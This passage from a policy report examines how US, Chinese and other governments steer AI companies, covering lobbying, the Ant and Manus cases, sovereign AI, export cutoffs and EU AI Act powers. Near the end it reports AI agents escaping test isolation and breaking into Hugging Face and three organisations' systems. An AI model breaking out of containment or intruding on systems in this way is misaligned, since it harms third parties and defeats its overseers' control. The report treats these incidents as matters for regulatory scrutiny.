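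Documents would provide stronger evidence. Investigators could check whether a rule's draft moved towards the company's proposed text after a meeting, and whether anyone else had asked for the same change. Notes made at the time could show what officials considered, as Intel's board materials did in the dispute over the government's stake. Researchers could also compare similar companies with and without access to officials, or similar decisions made with and without it. An official reversing a settled position straight after a call, with no other new information, would be more persuasive evidence than an official doing what he had always promised.

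By these standards, Sacks's call about the testing order is a fairly strong case. But companies had also been lobbying for a shorter testing period, so the evidence does not separate his effect from theirs. The National Guard case is stronger in one respect, because Trump himself named Huang's call as a reason, though politicians do not always give their real or main reasons.

### Whether public attention has weakened quiet lobbying

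Culpepper's argument suggests that AI companies will lose more often as voters take notice, and in Congress they have. It also explains some of their behaviour. One of Leading the Future's first advertisements, for a Republican candidate in Texas, did not mention AI directly, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025). The super PAC's campaign against Bores brought AI to voters' attention, which suited its opponents. Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, said he would welcome another such fight because it had "raised AI safety as a salient issue" (quoted by Calvin).

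The two largest networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries and then mostly withdrew. By late October, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis described by HR NEWS. Brockman also dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after protests from OpenAI employees, and the investor Ron Conway said he would give no more to Leading the Future.

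Politicians have also become more willing to oppose the industry. Governor Gavin Newsom of California, a long-time ally of technology companies, had resisted strict AI regulation but called for it in November 2026. But his state still relies heavily on taxes from people who have grown rich from AI, and Walters reports that its budget analyst expects severe shortfalls if the boom ends.

Lobbying can still work when voters are watching, especially if a company only needs to stop a bill. In the new Senate, Democrats may have 56 seats, four short of the 60 that most bills need, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. Opponents of a safety law therefore have several chances to block or weaken it. Hashim nonetheless expects Congress to pass strong AI legislation early in 2027, partly because members will be less afraid of industry money.

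Companies can also turn to agencies, where decisions attract less attention. The cryptocurrency industry's political action committee, Fairshake, spent $166 million in the 2026 elections, but in September the Senate blocked the industry's main bill, which received 49 of the 60 votes it needed. Two financial regulators then made nine moves to write cryptocurrency rules under their existing powers, according to CoinGape's *Coinbase Cuts Q3 Lobbying After CLARITY Act Senate Defeat, Here’s All* (2026). An investment manager cited in the article thought the industry had obtained better rules faster, but with less long-term certainty, since a future administration can change them. AI companies could similarly seek favourable rules through the Commerce Department.

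## How China and states without frontier labs differ

American AI companies can sue their government, fund its opponents and lobby against its bills. Chinese companies have much weaker legal and political protection, so their government can direct them without owning them. Most other countries have no frontier lab to direct. They buy AI from foreign companies that answer first to the American or Chinese government.

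### How China steers private AI firms

China's best-known AI developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, are private companies. They have to register a model before offering a chatbot based on it to the Chinese public. Since August 2023, any company whose generative AI could influence public opinion has had to assess its security and file the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under a technical standard from 2024, developers must write at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse, and show that it refuses at least 95 per cent of those sampled. The model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a separate set that it ought to answer, so a company cannot pass by making the model avoid every sensitive subject. By the end of March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services. China therefore has the kind of compulsory licence that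 the American testing order of June 2026 expressly avoids creating.

The Communist Party also has branches inside companies. Its constitution calls for one in any workplace with at least three party members, and company law requires firms to accommodate them. According to official figures, 73 per cent of private firms had a branch at the end of 2017. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. A branch in a private company usually has no such formal role, and outsiders know little about how much it affects an AI lab's decisions.

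State investors sometimes buy a small shareholding with special rights. In April 2021 a state-backed company bought 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops the Doubao chatbot. The deal let the company appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors, which gave it far more influence than 1 per cent of the votes normally would.

Officials can also decide who gets customers and computing power. At a technology park outside Beijing, the city government gives companies free computing worth tens of millions of dollars, according to a New York Times report summarised in enikos.gr's *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*. China's current five-year plan provides for the government to buy and lease computing services and to evaluate models. In October 2026 the state set up a company, China National Data Group, to pool data from different regions and industries. State telecoms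 operators and power utilities back it, according to The News International's *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy*. The government can withhold resources too. The Financial Times reported that in September 2025 the internet regulator told the largest technology firms to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

The state also invests in some of these "private" companies. Economists estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to enikos.gr. Chen (2026) reports in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* that this money has changed how the country's technology firms raise funds. But private investors in the United States put about $285 billion into AI in 2025 alone, so Beijing still needs private capital as well.

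### Why Beijing may not need to nationalise

The Cairo Review argues that these tools make formal nationalisation less necessary. If officials can already shape what a lab builds, whom it serves and which chips it uses, taking its shares would add little. A takeover could also drive away the engineers and entrepreneurs who made the lab useful. The Cairo Review therefore predicts that Beijing will build a "strategic exoskeleton" of state computing platforms, technical standards and public contracts around the companies. They would stay formally independent but find it hard to operate outside that structure.

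The essay lists five conditions under which Beijing might go further:

- a lab becomes indispensable and resists official guidance, especially on military or security uses;
- a model contributes to a serious cyberattack, biological threat or political disturbance;
- a war or acute crisis breaks out, for instance over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten the supply of chips;
- American or allied labs cross a dangerous threshold while China still relies on private firms whose interests differ from the state's;
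- officials lose control over computing because leading labs use offshore data centres, foreign clouds or foreign ownership structures.

The review lists political speech and foreign ownership among the triggers for a takeover in China, but not in the United States. Even when a trigger is present, it predicts that Beijing would first tighten licences, require access to models and issue direct instructions, and would seize a company only if those measures failed.

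The fourth condition, which the review calls perhaps the most important, may already have arisen with Anthropic's Mythos. No Chinese takeover of a lab has become public in the eight months since Anthropic announced the model. That is consistent with the argument, which is hard to disprove because almost any pressure short of seizure counts as steering. A better test is whether officials got what they wanted from a company that resisted or tried to leave.

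### Alibaba and Ant

Ant Group, a payments and lending company controlled by Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, planned to raise at least $34 billion in November 2020, which would have been the largest share sale in history. On 24 October Ma publicly criticised China's financial regulators and accused the country's banks of thinking like pawnshops. Regulators summoned him on 2 November. The next day, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale.

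In April 2021 China's market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for stopping merchants from selling on rival platforms. Financial regulators made its affiliate Ant Group reorganise as a company supervised by the central bank. In January 2023 Jack Ma agreed to give up control of Ant, cutting his share of the votes from more than 50 per cent to about 6 per cent. Six months later regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries 7.1 billion yuan.

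State investors did buy some shares. A fund linked to the internet regulator took 1 per cent of an Alibaba media subsidiary, and a company owned by the city of Hangzhou took 10 per cent of Ant's consumer-lending business. But these purchases came after regulators had forced the main changes. The state had removed China's most famous entrepreneur from control of the country's largest financial technology company without nationalising Ant or Alibaba.

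The regulators had reasons to act besides Ma's speech. Ant arranged a huge number of loans but kept only about 2 per cent of them on its own books, so banks would have borne most of the losses if borrowers defaulted. Other founders still concluded from the timing that public criticism was dangerous.

The campaign also helped to cut Alibaba's share price by about four-fifths between October 2020 and October 2022, although Covid lockdowns, a property slump and American threats to delist Chinese companies contributed. In February 2025 President Xi Jinping held a televised meeting with Ma and other founders. A week later Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years. Beijing wanted investment from a company it had spent years disciplining, so Chinese firms evidently have some structural power too, though it did not protect Ma when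 he challenged the regulators.

### Manus and the sale to Meta

Alibaba's business was mostly in China, where regulators could easily act against it. The Manus case tested what Beijing could do about a company that had moved abroad. The Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect created Manus, an AI agent for work such as research and coding. After an investment led by the American firm Benchmark, the company moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion.

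In January 2026, Chinese regulators began reviewing Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI startup Manus. In March they barred two co-founders from leaving China, and in April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, ordered the companies to cancel the deal. Meta had already completed the purchase and added Manus's technology to its products, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. Meta replied that the transaction "complied fully with applicable law", according to the Associated Press's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

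China's order to reverse the $2bn deal between Meta and Manus had more effect than a person briefed on it had suggested. That person told the Financial Times that undoing a finished deal was hard, and that Beijing mainly wanted to deter similar sales and gain leverage before a summit with President Trump. On 11 August Manus announced that it was becoming independent again and warned that some users might lose their data, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). By October it had raised $500 million, as Peng (2026) reported in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*.

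Manus nearly meets the Cairo Review's fifth condition, since Beijing objected to foreign ownership of technology that Chinese engineers had developed. As the review predicted, officials reversed the sale instead of taking over the company. They could do this because Manus still had research operations in Beijing and Wuhan and its founders were in China when the travel ban began. A founder who wanted to avoid the same treatment would have to leave earlier and take the whole team, so the reversal may discourage some sales but lead some founders to leave early.

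The Manus case doesn't show how Beijing would treat a frontier lab that refused a military order. Manus built its agent largely on other companies' models, and its owners wanted to sell the company, not defy the armed forces. But Beijing has begun to apply the same policy to model developers. According to Thubron's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion Manus deal over national security concerns*, officials reportedly told ByteDance, Moonshot AI and StepFun not to accept American investment without approval.

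### Four approaches to public AI

Governments outside the United States and China have few frontier AI companies to steer. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites figures from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, showing that the two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI and produce all 50 of the top-ranked general-purpose models. Other governments can still pay for computers, data sets or models that serve public needs. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025), a study from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, divides these efforts into four approaches.

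| Approach | How it works | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced provision | The state pays private firms to supply AI | India | The state learns little and may come to depend on its suppliers |
| Networked collaboration | The state funds universities and research institutes | Canada | Research networks struggle to match companies' money and scale |
| State-corporate fusion | State funds and officials own or run AI companies | United Arab Emirates | Outsiders cannot easily separate public benefit from private gain |
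| Public option | The state builds and runs a service alongside private ones | Japan | The state has to keep investing in staff and machines |

India's government arranged access to more than 18,000 advanced chips through ten private companies. The companies own the chips and rent them out at a discount for an initial three years. Arranging this was quick, but the programme gives work first to the lowest bidders, which encourages companies to offer old chips. India will also lose access to the chips when the contracts end unless it renews them.

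Canada has invested in AI talent. In 2017 it gave C$125 million to a research organisation that set up three AI institutes, which train researchers and advise companies. Canada later promised C$2 billion for computing, but in early 2025 its most powerful supercomputer ranked only 150th in the world.

Japan's public option is a supercomputer called ABCI, which a national research institute opened in 2018. Researchers and companies buy points to use it. The smallest purchase costs about $1,400, and a group may buy up to 600,000 points a year, or roughly $840,000 worth at the same rate. That is enough for many research projects but far too little to train a frontier model.

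The Emirati government owns part of the industry and has also paid a public institute to develop Falcon, a family of models that anyone can download. Sitaraman and Parek see mixing approaches like this as normal, because a country may buy its chips from one company, run its own data centre and leave applications to start-ups.

A state that owns a data centre gains more skill and control than one that rents, but it still depends on a chip supplier. ABCI runs on Nvidia hardware. In Britain, the designers of a supercomputer at Cambridge chose Intel chips partly because Intel's software can also run on other makers' hardware, whereas Nvidia's ties users to its own. But Britain's larger AI machine, in Bristol, uses more than 5,000 Nvidia chips.

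### State ownership in India and the Gulf

In China and the United States, a government shareholding raises the question of who controls a powerful company. India's reported interest in Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, has a different purpose, because India still has to create such a company. In 2025 the government chose Sarvam to build a national language model and gave it subsidised access to 4,096 Nvidia chips. The government might take a small stake in return, according to reports cited by Kalash. He considers the principle more important than the size of the stake, since taxpayers would own part of what they had helped to create by subsidising the chips.

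A stake in Sarvam would give the Indian government a share of any profit and perhaps some say over a foreign takeover, but it would not bring the company more chips or customers.

Gulf states have far more money to invest. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, owns part of G42, the leading Emirati AI company. G42's chairman is the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president, so the same small group can direct investment, regulation and purchasing. The Emirates have reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024 and have agreed with the United States to build a five-gigawatt data-centre campus. Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, HUMAIN, plans to spend more than $100 billion.

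This ownership has produced data centres and companies that private investors would probably not have funded. But G42's owners have had less freedom to choose its suppliers. Under American pressure, the company sold its Chinese investments and began removing Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024 and gained a seat on its board. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the Emirates later accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in return for access to chips.

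Mubadala and G42 also helped found MGX, an investment company that has bought shares in OpenAI and xAI. These stakes may bring Abu Dhabi profits and goodwill, but a small shareholder cannot make a lab serve a country that the US government has told it to cut off.

### Sovereign AI and the oil concessions

Jensen Huang of Nvidia has told governments that every country needs "sovereign AI", which Nvidia describes as a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data and workforce. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell "sovereign" cloud services that keep European customers' data in Europe. A country that buys these products may still rely on an American company for the chips, the software and the right to keep using them.

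*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey et al., 2026) compares these offers with the concessions that Western oil companies obtained in the Middle East in the last century, which gave them exclusive rights to look for and produce oil over large areas. Aramco, then American-owned, presented its work in Saudi Arabia as a partnership that would modernise the country. In Iran, the British company that later became BP answered disputes over profits with complicated royalty formulas, which shifted the argument from who should control the oil to how to calculate a payment.

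The comparison with oil is most useful on training workers. Oil companies taught local people to operate machinery but kept most engineering and research elsewhere, so governments still needed foreign experts when they took over the oilfields. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India, and Yew and colleagues ask how much of what such programmes teach would work with another company's products. A business that uses Nvidia's NeMo software in production needs a licence that starts at $4,500 per chip per year. At list price, licences for 10,000 chips would cost $45 million a year, on top of the hardware. Yew and colleagues suggest that governments measure how much knowledge a supplier transfers, as Aramco now does by scoring its suppliers on local training, research and wages.

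The analogy between AI companies and oil companies has limits, as those who draw it acknowledge. Oil companies wanted the oil under the host country, while AI companies are selling a product they already have. Data may be a partial equivalent, since a foreign firm can use a country's records to improve its models and then sell that country access to them. But few countries have data that a lab needs as badly as oil companies needed Saudi oil.

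This difference leaves AI buyers in a weaker position than the oil states. Saudi Arabia finished buying out Aramco's American owners in 1980, and it still had oil in the ground that the world needed. A government that seized a foreign company's data centre would get chips that would soon be outdated, and the supplier could refuse to sell replacements. But an AI buyer can choose among several suppliers and download free models, whereas an oil concession usually locked a country into one group of companies for decades.

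Whether sovereign AI reduces dependence depends on what the country runs for itself.

| Arrangement | If Washington blocks access | What the country still needs |
|---|---|---|
| American model used over the internet | Service stops | The supplier, for everything |
| "Sovereign" cloud run by an American company | Service may stop, even though the data are local | The supplier's software and cooperation |
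| National data centre running a downloaded model | The installed model keeps working | New chips, repairs and better models |
| National model trained at home | The model keeps working | New chips, researchers and money for the next version |

American law can require a US cloud company to hand over data it stores abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft France executive told the French Senate that he could not guarantee that the company would never give French data to US authorities without French approval. A supplier can also cut off a government on its own initiative. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for an Israeli military unit after press reports that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians.

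The third arrangement offers the best value for most countries. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state could run capable models for its most sensitive work for tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars, and adapt a downloaded model to its own languages for less than $10 million. A cluster of 100,000 chips of the kind used at the frontier costs $3 billion to $5 billion before any training. The cheaper system gives a government a fallback, but its model may be much weaker than the one it replaces. In a British and American test in July 2026, Moonshot's downloadable Kimi K3 broke all the way through a simulated company network in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven.

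### When Washington or Beijing cuts off access

In June 2026, American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and foreign customers suddenly lost access. Companies that had built the model into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks, and most had no contractual remedy because Anthropic was obeying the law. Buying the model through a large cloud platform gave no protection. Selected American organisations got their access back first. President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

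The shutdown lasted only 18 days, and the government had not aimed it at Europe. Foreign customers bring American labs a growing share of their revenue, which gives the labs a strong reason to resist another shutdown, though it did not prevent the first. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the effect with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made civilian GPS less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe eventually paid for its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington.

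The US government can also offer different countries different terms. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that gave 18 close allies the easiest access to advanced chips and capped sales to most other countries, including Poland and Portugal, both members of NATO. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before its main obligations took effect, and has since favoured promoting exports. At a summit in India in February 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, invited countries to adopt American technology while their own AI companies developed, according to MeriTalk. American packages would include those companies' products. A country that accepted would build its industry on components that Washington can restrict, though Kratsios denied that the aim was to lock countries in to American suppliers.

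Many governments and companies have adopted downloadable Chinese models to get round American controls. Neither the American nor the Chinese government can control copies that are already installed, but access to future versions is less certain. China has proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The controls would cover the core technology of models that are trained on sensitive data and either have at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) or rank among the world's top ten.

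The Chinese draft exempts open-source technology that is already public and promises simpler procedures for other open-source exports, so it would do little immediate harm to a country that runs a downloaded model. But installing a covered model in a foreign data centre would count as an export, which Beijing could delay or refuse. In July the United States was reportedly considering its own restrictions on Chinese downloadable models. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep lawful copies of the models they rely on, along with enough computers to run them.

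### What the European Union can enforce

The European Union's large market gives it influence that few other buyers have. Its AI Act applies to foreign companies that offer models in Europe. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from these companies, test their models and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

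The Commission may soon use these powers against OpenAI and Anthropic. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reported that Claude had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests, after a mistake at a testing partner gave it real internet access. People quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* said the Commission plans to open formal investigations as early as December but could wait until January.

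So far the Commission has only asked for information. Officials want to know how many incidents occurred, whether any affected European organisations and how the companies have changed their risk assessments. The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing them, according to a spokesperson.

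*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the break-ins. The act exempts research and testing done before a product goes on sale, and the break-ins happened during internal tests. But Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, including those that arise during development, and to report serious incidents. The Commission could therefore argue that a company already selling such models in Europe must also control the risks of its tests. If the companies' reading that the exemption applies prevailed, the EU would have little power over a model until its developer put it on sale, however much damage it did.

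Losing access to the EU market of about 450 million people would do a leading lab more lasting harm than a fine. A company with €40 billion in yearly sales would face a maximum fine of €1.2 billion, which a leading lab could probably pay. The Commission can also obtain internal documents that smaller countries would struggle to get, and other governments could learn from any findings it published.

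Companies have leverage too, because they can withhold products from the European market. Meta withheld some of its models from the EU in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation, so European businesses could not use tools available to their competitors. An EU investigation of an American company could also provoke the US government, since Trump has repeatedly accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

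The AI Act lets the Commission set conditions for selling a model or remove it from the market, but not keep a model available when another government orders its developer to withdraw it. European officials therefore could not have used the Act in June to put Fable 5 back online.
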